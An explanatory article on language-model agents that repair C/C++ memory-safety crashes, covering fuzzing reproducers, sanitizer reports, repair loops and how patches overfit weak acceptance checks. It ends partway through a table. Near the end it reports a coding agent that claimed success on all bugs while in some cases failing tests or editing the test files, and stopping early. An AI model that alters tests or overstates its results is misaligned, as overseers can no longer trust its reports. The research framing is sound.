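# Language-model repair agents guided by crash reproducers and sanitizers, and how their patches overfit

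## What a crash reproducer and a sanitizer tell a repair agent

In automated vulnerability repair, software rather than a programmer writes patches for security faults. Many current systems use a language-model agent, which is a model run inside a program that lets it read and edit source files, run commands and see the results. The faults are mainly memory-safety bugs in C and C++, languages that let a program write past the end of the memory it has reserved or keep using memory it has released. Such bugs can let an attacker run code on someone else's machine.

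In July 2026, OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service that tests open-source programs and reports their bugs, began attaching patches from CodeMender, a repair agent from Google DeepMind. Each patch must compile, stop the crash and pass the functionality tests (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*). During the beta phase, Google's engineers also review the patches. An agent working against such an automatic check edits and retries until the crash is gone, but the check may also accept a patch that stops the crash without fixing the underlying fault.

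### Fuzzing and the reproducer

Many of these crashes come from fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. A programmer writes a fuzzing harness, or fuzz target, which is a short function that takes an array of bytes and passes it to the code under test. According to the documentation of LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the fuzzer starts from a corpus of sample inputs, such as small PNG and JPG files for a graphics library, and changes them at random. If a changed input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus and later changes it too. The documentation's example program fails only on inputs that begin with "HI!", and the fuzzer finds one quickly because each correct character leads to a new branch of the code. When an input makes the program fail, the fuzzer writes that input to disk.

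The saved file is the reproducer, which papers also call a proof of concept (PoC) or a proof of vulnerability (PoV). According to Google's *Reproducing OSS-Fuzz issues*, every issue OSS-Fuzz files comes with a reproducer, and a single command runs the fuzz target on it. The build has to match, since some bugs appear only in 32-bit or only in 64-bit programs. Some crashes are also flaky, so Chromium's *Reproducing Crashes from ClusterFuzz* has developers run the file 100 times. For the same reason, a program may run once without crashing after a repair system edits it, even though the bug is still there.

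Human developers used this test before agents did. Google asks them to write a fix, replay the file and confirm that no crash occurs. Once they submit the fix, the service replays the file itself and closes the issue within a day.

### What the sanitizers detect

A C program that writes past the end of a buffer often does not crash. It overwrites adjacent memory and keeps running, and may fail much later in unrelated code. A sanitizer makes the failure appear earlier by having the compiler add checks to the program, which print a report when they fail.

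*Understanding AddressSanitizer* (2024), a guide from the security company Trail of Bits, explains how AddressSanitizer (ASan) checks a program's reads and writes. ASan keeps one byte of shadow memory for every 8 bytes of the program's own memory. A shadow byte of 0 means the program may use all eight bytes, a value from 1 to 7 means it may use only that many, counting from the start, and a negative value means it may use none. ASan also places strips of forbidden memory, called redzones, between neighbouring objects. Code that ASan adds to the program checks the shadow byte before each access and stops the program if it tries to access memory just past the end of a buffer.

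ASan misses some memory errors because it puts no redzones between the fields of a structure or the elements of an array, and it checks only whether an address is usable, not whether it belongs to the object the program meant to access. It does not report a stray write that lands inside another valid object. A report from ASan is therefore much stronger evidence than the absence of one. According to the manual for LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, users who suspect a false alarm should look again because it is most likely real.

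Three more sanitizers cover other errors. The table draws on the ASan manual and on the manuals for LLVM's *MemorySanitizer*, *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer* and *LeakSanitizer*.

| Sanitizer | What it detects | What happens at an error | Typical slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer (ASan) | Access outside heap, stack or global objects; use of memory after its release; double or invalid release | Prints a report and exits at the first error | 2x |
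| MemorySanitizer (MSan) | Use of memory that the program never initialised, for example in a branch condition | Prints a report and exits at the first error | 3x |
| UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) | Operations that the language leaves undefined, such as signed integer overflow, oversized shifts and use of null pointers | For most checks, prints a report and continues | Small |
| LeakSanitizer (LSan) | Memory that the program reserved, lost track of and never released | Reports after a check at the end of the process | Almost none before that check |

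By default, UBSan prints an error and lets the program continue, so a repair system that checks only the exit code can miss an overflow. The system must either build with the option that makes such errors fatal or search the log. LSan runs inside ASan on supported platforms, but MSan needs its own build, with every library instrumented. Replaying the reproducer in an ASan build therefore will not show that a patched program has begun to read uninitialised memory.

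### Reading a crash report

A hypothetical image reader parses files that store the width of a row in one byte and a transparency flag in the next, followed by the pixels. Each pixel takes 3 bytes, for red, green and blue, plus a fourth if the image is transparent.

```c
 1  unsigned char *new_row(const struct image *img) {
 2      return malloc(img->width * 3);
 3  }
 4
 5  unsigned char *read_row(const struct image *img, const unsigned char *data) {
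 6      size_t n = img->width * (img->has_alpha ? 4 : 3);
 7      unsigned char *row = new_row(img);
 8      memcpy(row, data, n);
 9      return row;
10  }
```

The function `new_row` reserves 3 bytes per pixel whatever the flag, while `read_row` copies 4 for a transparent image. The fuzz target reads the two header bytes, checks that enough pixel bytes follow, calls `read_row` and releases the result. Eventually the fuzzer tries a 42-byte file: a 10, a 1 and 40 bytes of pixels. The row gets 30 bytes and receives 40. Shortened a little, ASan's report would look like this:

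```
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: heap-buffer-overflow on address 0x50300000005e
WRITE of size 40 at 0x50300000005e thread T0
    #0 in __asan_memcpy
    #1 in read_row row.c:8
    #2 in LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput fuzz_row.c:9
0x50300000005e is located 0 bytes after 30-byte region
allocated by thread T0 here:
    #0 in malloc
    #1 in new_row row.c:2
    #2 in read_row row.c:7
    #3 in LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput fuzz_row.c:9
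```

The top line gives the error type, a heap buffer overflow, which is an access outside a block of memory that the program reserved while running. The next line gives the kind and size of the access, a write of 40 bytes. When one line of code both reads and writes, the word WRITE helps identify the faulty access, as UNSW's student guide *heap-buffer-overflow* explains for copying from one array to another. Here it shows that the overflow is in `row`, the destination, not in `data`.

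The crash stack comes next, listing the function calls in progress when the program stopped, with the innermost at the top. Frame 0 is ASan's own version of the copying function, so the crash site in the reader's code is line 8, in `read_row`.

The line after the stack gives the bad address relative to the nearest block. It is 0 bytes after a 30-byte region, so it is the first byte past the end. (In shadow memory the block appears as three zeros and a 6, and the thirty-first byte is the seventh of its group.) The allocation stack at the bottom shows that the program allocated the block on line 2, in `new_row`. If the program had used a block after freeing it, the report would also contain a stack for the free.

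An experienced reader can nearly diagnose the bug from this report, because the program copied 40 bytes into a 30-byte block, and a transparent pixel takes 4 bytes while an opaque one takes 3. But the report does not show which line is at fault. Either line 8 copies too much or line 2 reserves too little. Which one is wrong depends on what a transparent row should contain, and that is not in the report. In *SoK*, a survey of 64 repair tools, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish the vulnerability location, where the fault resides, from the fix location, the lines that need to change, and note that the two may differ.

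### The repair loop

Meta released a deliberately simple repair program alongside AutoPatchBench, its set of 136 C and C++ bugs for testing such tools. It gives the model the crash stack and the source of the functions in it, and then follows a loop that most repair agents elaborate in one way or another. In general form:

1. Build the vulnerable program with the right sanitizer, run the reproducer and save the report.
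2. Give the model the report and some of the source code, or tools for finding the code.
3. Let the model edit the code.
4. Rebuild. If the build fails, return the compiler's errors to the model and go back to step 3.
5. Replay the reproducer. If a sanitizer reports an error, return the new report and go back to step 3.
6. Run the existing tests, if there are any. If one fails, return its output and go back to step 3.
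7. Accept the patch and stop.

A limit on attempts, time or money ends the loop if no patch passes. Meta's program omits the tests in step 6. In Meta's trial, it allowed five steps per conversation with the model and then started a new conversation, up to ten times, to keep the model from continuing a wrong line of reasoning. *OSS-CRS* (2026), a framework for running repair systems on open-source projects, provides steps 4 to 6 as three commands that any agent can call: `apply-patch-build`, `run-pov` and `run-test`.

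All the feedback in this loop concerns the build, one crashing input and whatever the tests cover. Once the patch builds, the input no longer crashes the program and the tests pass, the model gets no more feedback, even if it was unsure of its edit. Retries do produce more accepted patches. Of the 73 that Meta's program obtained with Llama 4 Maverick, 44 came on the first attempt and the others needed retries, with no sign of a plateau by the tenth. Meta reads this as a case for more retries, but the case is weaker than it looks. The count covers patches that built and did not crash on replay, and each retry is also another chance to find an edit that stops the crash without fixing the bug.

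### The basic oracle

The automatic test that decides whether to accept a patch is the oracle. Write *P*ₚ for the program after patch *p*, *x* for the reproducer and *T* for the set of existing tests. The basic oracle is then:

accept(*p*) = *P*ₚ builds, and *P*ₚ runs *x* without a sanitizer error, and *P*ₚ passes every test in *T*.

Correctness is a stronger condition. If *I* is the set of all possible inputs:

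correct(*p*) = *P*ₚ builds, and for every *y* in *I*, *y* does not trigger the fault and *P*ₚ treats *y* as the program is meant to.

A patch is accepted based on its results for the crashing input *x* and the test inputs in *T*, but it is correct only if the program behaves as intended on every input in *I*. For most programs, nobody has written down the intended behavior. Sometimes *T* is also empty. For example, VulnLoc+, the collection of C bugs that *ExploreRepair* (2026) uses for its C and C++ trials, has reproducers but no unit tests.

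The image reader illustrates the size of the gap. Suppose there are no tests, and consider only patches that make the reader reject certain widths. Any such patch passes if it rejects width 10. It can reject or allow each of the other 255 values of a one-byte width, so 2²⁵⁵ patches of this kind pass. All of them are wrong, because the reader should read 10-pixel rows. Adding a test with an image 64 pixels wide would eliminate the half that reject 64.

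Repair papers call an accepted patch "plausible" because it may still be wrong. *PatchIsland* (2026) defines the term by the same sequence of compiling, replaying and testing, and gives the removal of a critical function as an example of a plausible but wrong patch. In the manual audit in *CodeMechanic* (2026), 17 of that tool's own 51 plausible patches broke intended functionality.

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) makes replay a stricter test of cause and effect by requiring the crash to occur before the patch, stop after it and return when the system removes the patch. All 23 patches in its trial passed. The test guards against reproducers that are flaky or never worked, a problem that forced *ExploreRepair* to drop bugs from VulnLoc+ because their reproducers caused no failure even in the vulnerable program. Passing shows that the patch stopped the crash, but an edit that refuses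 10-pixel rows stops it as reliably as a repair does.

The oracle can also wrongly reject a patch. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a benchmark of Linux kernel crashes, some patches resolved the original crash but still failed because the reproducer went on to trigger a separate, older bug elsewhere in the system.

### Four patches for the image reader

Each of these edits builds, and each stops the crash on the 42-byte file:

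1. Reject width 10: `read_row` returns nothing for a row of 10 pixels.
2. Delete the write: the `memcpy` on line 8 goes.
3. Stop writing at the end of the buffer: line 8 copies at most 3 bytes per pixel.
4. Allocate 4 bytes per pixel in `new_row` when the image is transparent.

With no tests to run, the basic oracle accepts all four, and the loop ends with whichever the model happens to write first.

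Rejecting width 10 does not fix the fault. The reader still allocates 33 bytes for a transparent row of 11 pixels and writes 44. The patch also makes the reader refuse opaque 10-pixel rows that it used to read correctly. *ContraFix* (2026) sorts accepted patches into those that are correct, those that are incomplete or specific to the reproducer, and those that damage behaviour. This edit would fit both of the last two categories.

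Deleting the write ends the overflow for every width, but it also means that images are no longer read. Each row holds whatever was in that memory before, whether the image is opaque or transparent, and a program that displayed the row would be using uninitialised memory. MSan detects that error, but the replay runs in an ASan build, which does not.

Stopping at the end of the buffer is the most tempting of the wrong patches, because many real repairs are bounds checks. Opaque images still work, and writing a row no longer overflows the buffer. But a transparent 10-pixel row keeps only 30 of its 40 bytes, which hold seven whole pixels and the red and green of the eighth. Code that later draws the row at 4 bytes per pixel will read 40 bytes from a 30-byte block, causing an out-of-bounds read in another function. The replay doesn't trigger this read because the fuzz target releases the row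 without drawing it.

Allocating 4 bytes per pixel corrects the assumption that caused the bug. Transparent rows of any width now fit, and opaque rows get the same memory as before. This is the only correct patch of the four, and the only one that edits a function outside the crash stack.

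## Wrong patches that passed the tests before language models

Repair tools were deleting code to pass their tests years before language models wrote patches. The best known of these tools is GenProg. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs, including the PHP interpreter and the image library libtiff. When other researchers examined the patches, they found correct patches for two of the 105 bugs.

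### How GenProg searched

GenProg starts with a buggy program and a set of tests, of which at least one fails. It then runs an evolutionary search, which Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, describe in roughly these steps:

1. Run the tests and note which statements execute in the failing ones. These are the places to edit.
2. Create a population of random patches. Each deletes code or copies in code from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that logic written wrongly in one place is probably right in another.
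3. Apply each patch, run the tests and score the patch by a weighted count of the tests it passes.
4. Pick some of the patches at random, favouring high scores, then recombine and alter them to make the next population.
5. Stop when a patch passes every test or the time runs out.

Like GenProg, repair agents edit, build, test and try again, but they choose the next edit differently. GenProg could not read error messages, so only the test score guided its search. For most of the 105 bugs, only one test failed, which left no partial progress for the search to reward. RSRepair, a later tool also published as TrpAutoRepair, replaced the evolutionary search with single random edits, and its developers reported that it found patches faster. A single crash reproducer gives an equally coarse signal, but an agent also gets the sanitizer's report.

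### The 2015 re-examination

For *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) downloaded the published patches of GenProg, RSRepair and AE. They rebuilt the patched programs, reran the tests and compared the outputs with the correct ones. Then they checked by hand whether each passing patch fixed its bug.

| Tool | Patches examined | Patches that really passed the tests | Correct patches | Bugs with a correct patch |
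|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 2 of 105 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 2 of 24 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 3 of 105 |

Most of the GenProg patches had never passed the tests. Of libtiff's 78 test scripts, 73 checked only that the program exited with code 0, regardless of the image it produced. The PHP setup was worse. The script that tested each patch was written in PHP and ran on the patched interpreter, so a patch could break the script testing it. If the script crashed, GenProg discarded the part of the exit status that recorded the crash and accepted the patch.

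Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 GenProg patches that did pass had the same effect as removing one statement or block, or inserting one `return` or `exit`. Typically one test exercised a faulty feature that no other test used, so removing the feature made every test pass. After one such patch, gzip could no longer decompress non-empty files.

Some deletions created vulnerabilities. A check in libtiff was meant to stop integer overflows, but a coding mistake made it reject valid input. The failing test contained valid input, and no test contained an overflow, so the tools removed the check. This restored an old vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code. In other programs, the patches eliminated memory-management errors by removing calls that release memory, which usually causes a leak. Qi and colleagues point out that human developers sometimes do this too.

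GenProg still produced no correct patches when given better tests. The researchers repaired the scripts, added a test to expose each wrong patch and ran the tool again. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all wrong. After the researchers added two more tests, it produced none. One likely reason is that GenProg could only delete and copy existing code. A later tool, SPR, had a set of possible edits that included correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could have generated only three of those patches.

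This part of the result may not apply to language models, which can write code that appears nowhere in the program. A stricter test could lead an agent to a correct patch where GenProg, given the same test, found no patch. But a larger choice of edits also includes more wrong patches that pass. Long and Rinard (2016) found in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* that such patches are relatively abundant, and concluded that a tool whose search is no better than random needs information beyond the tests.

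### Kali, a tool that only removes functionality

If nearly all the passing patches were deletions, a tool that only deleted functionality should do about as well. Qi and colleagues built such a tool, Kali. It ranks statements by how likely they are to be involved in the failure and tries three kinds of edit on the top 500. First it forces `if` conditions to be always true or always false, then it inserts a `return` before a statement, and finally it removes statements. It accepts the first patch that passes all the tests.

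Kali had at most 1,700 candidate patches to try for each bug it patched, and it usually finished in tens of minutes. It found passing patches for 27 of the 105 bugs, compared with 18 for GenProg and 27 for AE. Three of Kali's patches were correct, so it matched or beat all three older tools.

Kali's inventors thought its patches could show developers where a fault lay, since many of them modified the same line that the developer later changed, but they did not recommend Kali for repair. Deletion is sometimes the correct fix. For two of Kali's three correct patches, the developer had also only deleted an `if` statement. A year later, other researchers proposed a rule against patches that only delete code, which would have rejected those two.

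### Smith and colleagues' held-out tests

Qi and colleagues had to judge patches one by one. Also in 2015, Smith and colleagues measured overfitting automatically by giving the repair tool one set of tests and judging its patches with another.

The researchers needed programs with two thorough and independent sets of tests, and found them in a beginners' C course. Students had submitted 998 distinct buggy versions of six small assignments, such as finding the median of three numbers. For each assignment, the instructor had written one set of tests from the description. The researchers made the second set mainly with KLEE, a tool that analyses a program's paths and generates inputs to cover them. This second set exercised every branch of the instructor's solution.

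The main experiment used the 778 versions that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. GenProg and TrpAutoRepair each received 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of those tests, with 20 random seeds for each combination of version and percentage, for a total of 62,240 attempts per tool. GenProg found a patch in 25.9 percent of its attempts and TrpAutoRepair in 31.1 percent. Every patch passed all the tests its tool had been given. On the held-out tests, the median patch from each tool passed 75 percent.

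More complete tests gave better patches. The source of the tests also mattered. Patches built to pass the KLEE tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built to pass the instructor's tests did on the KLEE tests. The tools did the most harm to programs that already passed most of their tests, where a patch was more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them. A mature C library with one crashing input usually passes most of its tests too.

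The students overfitted too, and the tools did no worse. However, the programs were tiny, and only 76 of the 8,884 test failures were segmentation faults, so the percentages are weak evidence about memory-safety repair in large projects. Evaluations of repair agents also use held-out checks to detect overfitting, as this study did.

### Opad: fuzzing the patched program

For a crash, part of the missing information comes cheaply. Nobody has to write down the right output to know that a program should not read past the end of a buffer, so a fuzzer can generate new tests and a memory checker can judge them. Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues (2017), in *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair*, built this into a filter called Opad, which works on patches from any tool:

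1. Give the developers' non-crashing test inputs to the fuzzer AFL, which alters them until it has found no new path through the program for two hours.
2. Run the old and new inputs on both the buggy program and the patched one. Look for crashes, and use the memory checker Valgrind to look for memory errors and leaks.
3. Count the inputs on which the patched program does worse than the buggy one. Reject the patch if there are any.

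In the notation of the basic oracle, with *P* for the unpatched program and the fuzzed inputs added to *T*, the simplest form of the count is:

O(*p*) = the number of *t* in *T* such that *P* passes *t* and *P*ₚ fails *t*.

The comparison with the buggy program is needed because large programs contain other bugs, and a crash caused by one of those should not count against a correct patch. For 53 percent of the bugs in the trial, a correctly patched program failed some input that the buggy program had also failed.

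Opad can therefore miss a bug that a patch fails to fix. With the patch that makes the image reader reject rows of 10 pixels, a transparent row of 11 still overflows, as it did before the patch. Opad would not count that row, so it would keep the patch.

Opad rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches, or 75 percent. A single libtiff bug accounted for 248 of the wrong patches, all of them rejected, and without it the rate falls to 73 of 179, or about 41 percent. Opad also rejected correct patches for three bugs, because the repaired program ran further and hit a fault that the original bug had hidden.

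Opad's filtering led SPR to a correct repair for a bug in libtiff. A condition sent some well-formed images to a routine meant for malformed ones. SPR's first patches added `&& 0` to the condition, so the routine never ran. Yang and colleagues found that the patched program crashed on fuzzed malformed images, because nothing cleaned up a bad value that it later used as an array index. Opad rejected 13 such patches before SPR found the correct one.

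### Fix2Fit: fuzzing to tell patches apart

An ordinary fuzzer prefers inputs that reach new code. Two patches may differ only in a number inside one condition, and an input that distinguishes them need not reach any new code at all. Gao, Mechtaev and Roychoudhury (2019), in *Crash-Avoiding Program Repair*, illustrate the problem with a bug that OSS-Fuzz found in FFmpeg, a video and audio library. A decoder could write `width + 4` bytes to a buffer, but it rejected an image only if fewer than `width + 3` bytes remained. Their tool, Fix2Fit, starts with 1,807 patches that all stop the crash on the reproducer. Four of them show what new inputs can and cannot settle:

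| The decoder rejects the image if the remaining space is | Space = `width + 2` | Space = `width` | Space = `width + 4` |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than `width + 2` | Overflows; patch discarded | | |
| more than `width + 1` | Rejects | Overflows; patch discarded | |
| less than `width + 5` | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects a valid image |
| less than `width + 4` (correct) | Rejects | Rejects | Decodes |

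Fix2Fit finds such inputs as follows:

1. Generate patches that change an assignment, change a condition or put a condition around a statement, and keep those that pass the existing tests.
2. Group the patches whose new expressions take the same values on every input so far.
3. Alter an input and run it. If it reaches the patched code, compute the value of every patch's expression in that one run.
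4. Split any group whose members now disagree, and discard the patches that crash or trigger ASan or UBSan.
5. Keep inputs that split groups, even if they reach no new code, and alter them more often than others. Then return to step 3.

The more groups of patches an input splits, compared with the best input so far, the more effort the fuzzer spends on nearby inputs. Gao and colleagues used splits rather than crashes to guide the fuzzer because a crash can depend on one exact value, as in a division by zero, and nearby inputs may reveal nothing. By contrast, when an input makes two patches disagree, nearby inputs often separate other patches.

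On 81 bugs from six OSS-Fuzz projects, Fix2Fit removed up to 60 percent of the candidate patches. When someone supplied the correct results for five to ten of the new inputs, the reduction rose to 93 percent. The `width + 5` patch shows why those results helped. It wrongly rejects images that fit exactly, but sanitizers can't detect this error because it never causes a crash.

Repair agents use sanitizers to judge patches, much as Gao and colleagues did, and some developers also fuzz an agent's finished patch. Grouping patches suits agents less well, since an agent usually offers one patch at a time rather than a thousand variants of a condition.

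### ExtractFix and VulnFix: working out the condition

Another family of tools asks what must be true for the program not to crash, and builds the patch from the answer. ExtractFix gets its condition from the rule that the sanitizer enforces. In the image reader, the rule at the crash site is that the copy must fit in the block:

*n* ≤ size of `row`.

ExtractFix then works out what the condition requires at an earlier point in the code, where a repair could go. For a transparent image of width *w*, *n* is 4*w* and the block holds 3*w* bytes, so the copy fits only if 4*w* ≤ 3*w*, which means *w* = 0. At the start of `read_row`, the condition is therefore that the image is opaque or its width is zero. The tool looks for an edit that guarantees this and uses a constraint solver to check the result for every width at once, whereas replaying the crash tests only one width.

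VulnFix finds a condition by experiment. It stops the program at a possible repair location, changes the values of variables there, lets the program continue and records whether it crashes. It then infers, from many such runs, a condition that separates safe states from crashing ones. On the image reader, it could reach the same result as ExtractFix without algebra.

But more than one repair satisfies the condition. One is to allocate 4 bytes per pixel, so that every copy fits. Another is to add a guard at the top of `read_row` that refuses every transparent image. Unlike rejecting only width 10, this guard prevents the overflow for all inputs, but the program can no longer read transparent images.

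In 2018, Lo, Le Goues and two co-authors found that these constraint-based tools also overfit. Hu and colleagues retested several of them on a new collection of 144 C and C++ vulnerabilities for a 2025 survey. Their tests included Senx, which checks safety rules written by experts, and neural tools trained on past fixes, such as VulRepair and VulMaster. A patch passed if it stopped the exploit and passed any available tests. It counted as correct if it was equivalent to the developer's fix.

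| Tool | Bugs attempted | Candidate patches that passed | Bugs correctly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnFix | 135 | 24 of 25 | 14 |
| ExtractFix | 69 | 3 of 16 | 1 |
| Senx | 85 | 3 of 19 | 0 |
| VulRepair | 81 | 175 of 4,050 | 0 |
| VulMaster | 81 | 66 of 4,050 | 2 |

The condition-based tools failed mostly because they produced no patch. VulnFix had no candidate for 110 of its 135 bugs, and 10 of its 24 passing patches were not equivalent to the developer's. Finding the right place to edit was also hard. ExtractFix identified the correct statements in 6 of the 19 cases where it gave an answer. In the basic agent loop, no tool calculates a condition, so the model has to work one out from the crash report and the code.

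### Wrong patches as temporary protection

Hu and colleagues attribute the overfitting of these tools to patches that add an `if` that makes the vulnerable code unreachable. They do not count how often this happens. They argue that such patches are still useful because they can block an attack while a developer turns them into a proper repair. Their example is CVE-2017-6838, a vulnerability in the library audiofile. The developer's fix checks whether a buffer size would overflow and limits the allocation so that the program can carry on. VulnFix found an equivalent condition, but its patch ends the program when the condition is violated, so a developer would only need to change what the program does in that case.

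ClearView, an older tool, gives the argument some support. It learned conditions that held while Firefox ran normally and enforced them when an attack broke one. It was designed to keep the browser running, without guaranteeing a correct repair. In a trial against a hostile team, it blocked attacks on 9 of 10 vulnerabilities, and the patched browsers still handled 57 unfamiliar harmless pages correctly. Qi and colleagues judged at least four of the nine patches correct.

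Both examples depend on a condition that covers the whole vulnerability. A guard fitted to one reproducer leaves the program open to other attacks, and the libtiff patch that deleted an overflow check made the program less safe. Someone should also know that the patch is temporary, because OSS-Fuzz will close the issue once the reproducer stops crashing.

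## How repair agents work through a sanitizer report

Early attempts to repair crashes with large language models skipped the search for the fault. Pearce and colleagues took the edit location from the developer's own patch, so the model only had to rewrite the code there. VRpilot (2024) added a feedback loop. The model reasons about the bug before it writes a patch, and if the patch fails, the next prompt includes the output of the compiler, the sanitizer or the tests.

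Later systems make the model find the fault as well. *Logs In, Patches Out* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) presents San2Patch, which needs only sanitizer logs and source code. Its four stages are understanding the vulnerability, locating the fault, choosing a strategy and writing the patch. *PATCHAGENT* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent choose the order of its steps, so it can look up code, test a patch and then look up more code in one conversation. *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS-Fuzz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeRover-S, which adapts AutoCodeRover, an agent that resolves GitHub issues, to OSS-Fuzz crashes.

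### What goes into the prompt

PatchAgent rewrites the sanitizer's report before the model reads it. A parser removes memory addresses and shadow bytes, recalculates offsets and object sizes, and adds explanations of technical terms and suggestions for the repair. For the image reader, it would remove the address `0x50300000005e` but keep the write of 40 bytes to a 30-byte block. When Yu and colleagues switched this step off in a trial with GPT-4o on 75 bugs, the share of bugs with an accepted patch fell from 77 to 64 percent. PatchAgent accepts a patch if it builds, stops the crash, passes the functional tests and adds no memory leak.

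CodeRover-S extends the sanitizer report with the other functions that ran, because the fix may belong in a function that is not on the crash stack. One of its test bugs is in Kamailio, a server for internet telephony. AddressSanitizer stopped the program while it was parsing a quoted parameter, but the developer fixed the bug in `skip_name`, which had already returned and so was not on the stack. To find such functions, CodeRover-S compiles the program with a hook at the start and end of every function and then runs the reproducer.

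The list helped less than the example suggests. Removing it raised the share of bugs for which CodeRover-S produced no patch from 7.9 to 9.6 percent, but lowered the share whose patch compiled without stopping the crash from 19.2 to 17.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the list mainly helps the agent find places to edit and does not necessarily make the edits work.

The reproducer's bytes can help too. In the image reader's 42-byte file, the second byte is the transparency flag, which does not appear in the crash report. Some systems put a reproducer's bytes in the prompt, while others only use the file for replay.

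The prompt also contains instructions. A typical template, printed in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), asks the model to fix only the vulnerability, preserve all existing functionality and change as few lines as possible. A one-line guard at the crash site satisfies the last instruction well. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tells the agents it tests to target the root cause, but the two commands it provides for checking the fix only compile the program and replay the reproducer.

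### Finding the faulty code

PatchAgent's model has two ways to look up code. `viewcode` returns a range of lines from a file, and `find_definition` returns the place where the program defines a name. A language server, which code editors also use to jump to definitions, handles `find_definition` requests.

Yu and colleagues use a bug in WASM3, an interpreter for WebAssembly programs, to show why these tools are not enough. The function `GetOpInfo` uses a number from the input as an index into a table without checking that the table is long enough. It returns a pointer past the table's end, and the program crashes when the caller uses that pointer. By then `GetOpInfo` has returned, so it is missing from the crash stack.

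A basic agent with both tools looked at three lines around the crash, then found where the caller had set the pointer. Without looking up `GetOpInfo`, it guessed that the caller was misusing the number and added a check there, but the patch failed validation. When Yu and colleagues restarted the agent, it kept writing similar patches. A human expert followed the pointer into `GetOpInfo`, noticed the table's name in the report, and put the bounds check before the lookup.

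PatchAgent automates some of these steps. When the model views a line from the crash report, the system also looks up names near that line. When the model looks up where a variable gets its value, the system shows the code and follows the other names it depends on, up to a limit. For the WASM3 bug, one request returned information that would otherwise have taken four. Without this mechanism, the share of the 75 bugs that received an accepted patch fell from 77 to 63 percent.

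General-purpose coding agents rely less on special tools. Xu and colleagues tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which mostly read files and ran shell commands. It could also write its own scripts to search the code, which gave it more freedom than a fixed list of lookups, but it wasn't required to trace a pointer back to its origin.

### Writing an edit that builds

A model can return a whole rewritten function, a pair of old and new snippets, or a diff, which lists the removed and added lines with their line numbers. Models often get these numbers wrong, and then the patch cannot be applied. PatchAgent corrects the numbers by searching the file for the passage that differs least from the unchanged lines around each edit.

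The same component fixes wrong positions in lookup requests. It also widens requests for very short code ranges to a minimum length, adding equal numbers of lines before and after. Switching off all these corrections cut the share of accepted patches from 77 to 39 percent, the largest drop in the trial. Much of PatchAgent's advantage over a basic agent therefore came from correcting clerical errors.

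A patch can also fail to compile because the model has invented a field that a data structure doesn't have. In C, the structure's definition is often in a separate header file that the model has not read. CodeRover-S parses the source files and gives the model a list of the variables available at the place it wants to edit, with their types. When this list, the call graph and feedback from earlier attempts were all switched off, the share of bugs whose patch did not compile rose from 1.1 to 5.1 percent.

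Systems also need a way to undo edits. RoboDuck, an entry in a US government competition described below, records edits in a virtual copy of the file system, so the agent can apply a patch in parts and undo any of them.

### What a failed attempt returns

When a patch fails, a fixed workflow adds the patch and its logs to the prompt and runs the same sequence again. A single agent receives the error and can respond by reading more code. In a multi-agent system, a separate agent often analyzes the failure and chooses which step to repeat. With GPT-5, Xu and colleagues' multi-agent system patched most of its easy bugs in five agent calls, but one hard bug took 60.

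New attempts often resemble the old ones. In one bug from the PatchAgent study, the program copied a string that could be null. The model repeatedly wrote patches that stored a null pointer in that case, but other code measured the stored string's length without checking for null. A correct patch stored an empty string. To make attempts more varied, PatchAgent includes samples of its failed patches in later prompts, with an instruction not to write similar ones. CodeRover-S likewise lists the files, functions and patches it has already tried, and instructs the model to try different locations and strategies. Neither tool's prompts include wrong patches that passed the checks, because the run ends when a patch passes.

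Yu and colleagues collected 33,336 rejected patches during their evaluation. About 45 percent had syntax errors, 49 percent failed the security test and 6 percent broke a functional test. The last group, roughly 1,900 patches, had stopped the crash, so CodeRover-S would have accepted them because it runs no functional tests.

The models in PatchAgent, like older repair tools, sometimes dealt with a use-after-free by deleting the call that freed the memory. Yu and colleagues added LeakSanitizer to detect the resulting leaks and reject such patches.

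Checks like these are slow. Validation took 74 to 82 percent of PatchAgent's running time, which gives developers a reason to replay only a few inputs in the repair loop, even when the fuzzer has found many.

### When the agent stops

In each round of PatchAgent, the model can look up code and revise its patch until one passes or the round's budget runs out. If the budget runs out first, the system starts a new round with an empty conversation. CodeRover-S allows up to three rounds of feedback. If no patch has passed by then, it returns the best one so far, such as one that at least compiles.

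A general-purpose agent usually decides for itself when it has finished, so tests and crashing inputs give little protection if the agent can edit them or choose not to run them. In Xu and colleagues' trial, Claude Code reported success on all 19 bugs. When the researchers ran the full test suites, they found three cases in which the patched program failed a test or the agent had modified the test files. In one of these cases, an endless loop in the server program ZooKeeper, Claude Code stopped after its first change without trying every crashing input.

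Giving an agent a larger budget seldom changes whether it solves a bug. Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from $5 to $25 per bug. They counted a bug as solved only if the patch stopped many related crashing inputs and preserved the program's output on benign ones. The share solved rose from 59.2 to 61.5 percent, with no further gain above $15. At the $5 limit, Codex used up its budget on only 6.6 percent of the bugs, so most of its wrong patches came from runs that ended with money left.

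### Success rates and the oracles behind them

The published success rates count accepted patches, and the tests for acceptance differ.

| System and model | Bugs | Oracle | Bugs with an accepted patch |
|---|---|---|---|
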